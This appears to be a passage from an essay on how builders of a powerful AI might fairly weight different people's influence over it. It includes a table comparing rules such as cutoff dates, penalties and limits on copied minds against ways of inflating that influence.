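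The builders could reduce this conflict by promising only to ignore any increase in a family's or group's total influence after a certain day, leaving open how later children would share that influence. This would remove the main reward for inflation without excluding the children completely. But children in fast-growing families would still have less influence than others.

The table shows whether each way of gaining influence would still work if the organisers kept to the rule. Bulk citizenship and false returns matter only under per-state weighting.

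| Rule | Extra births | Bulk citizenship and false returns | Copied minds | Killing rivals | Who loses unfairly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-notice date | Only if they began before the announcement | Yes, if officials act quickly | Yes | Yes | Children born after the date |
| Distant pre-committed date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Countries that can't easily raise births |
| Retroactive date | No | No, but old false entries remain | No | Yes, unless the AI counts the dead | Everyone born since the date |
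| Ignoring deliberate changes | Yes, if the AI can't prove the motive | Yes, if the AI can't prove the motive | Yes, if the AI can't prove the motive | Yes, unless the AI restores the victims' influence | Children whose government wanted more influence |
| Penalties | Not if detection is likely | Yes, if detection is unlikely | Yes, if the rule comes after the copying | Not if detection is likely | Citizens who opposed the policy |
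| Older people admit the rest | No, unless they choose to reward it | No, if they check identities | No, unless they choose to admit copies | Yes | Younger people, until the others admit them |
| Later children share their parents' influence | No | Yes | No, if copies share the original's influence | Yes | Children in large families |
| Fixed votes for states | Only for groups inside a state | Only for groups inside a state | Only for groups inside a state | Only for groups inside a state, or if a state disappears | People in fast-growing states |
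| Limits on copies' votes | Yes | Yes | No, if officials can find the copies | Yes | Copies who broke no law |
| Two-stage definition of "human" | Only at the first stage | No | Only at the first stage | Only at the first stage | Anyone the definition leaves out |
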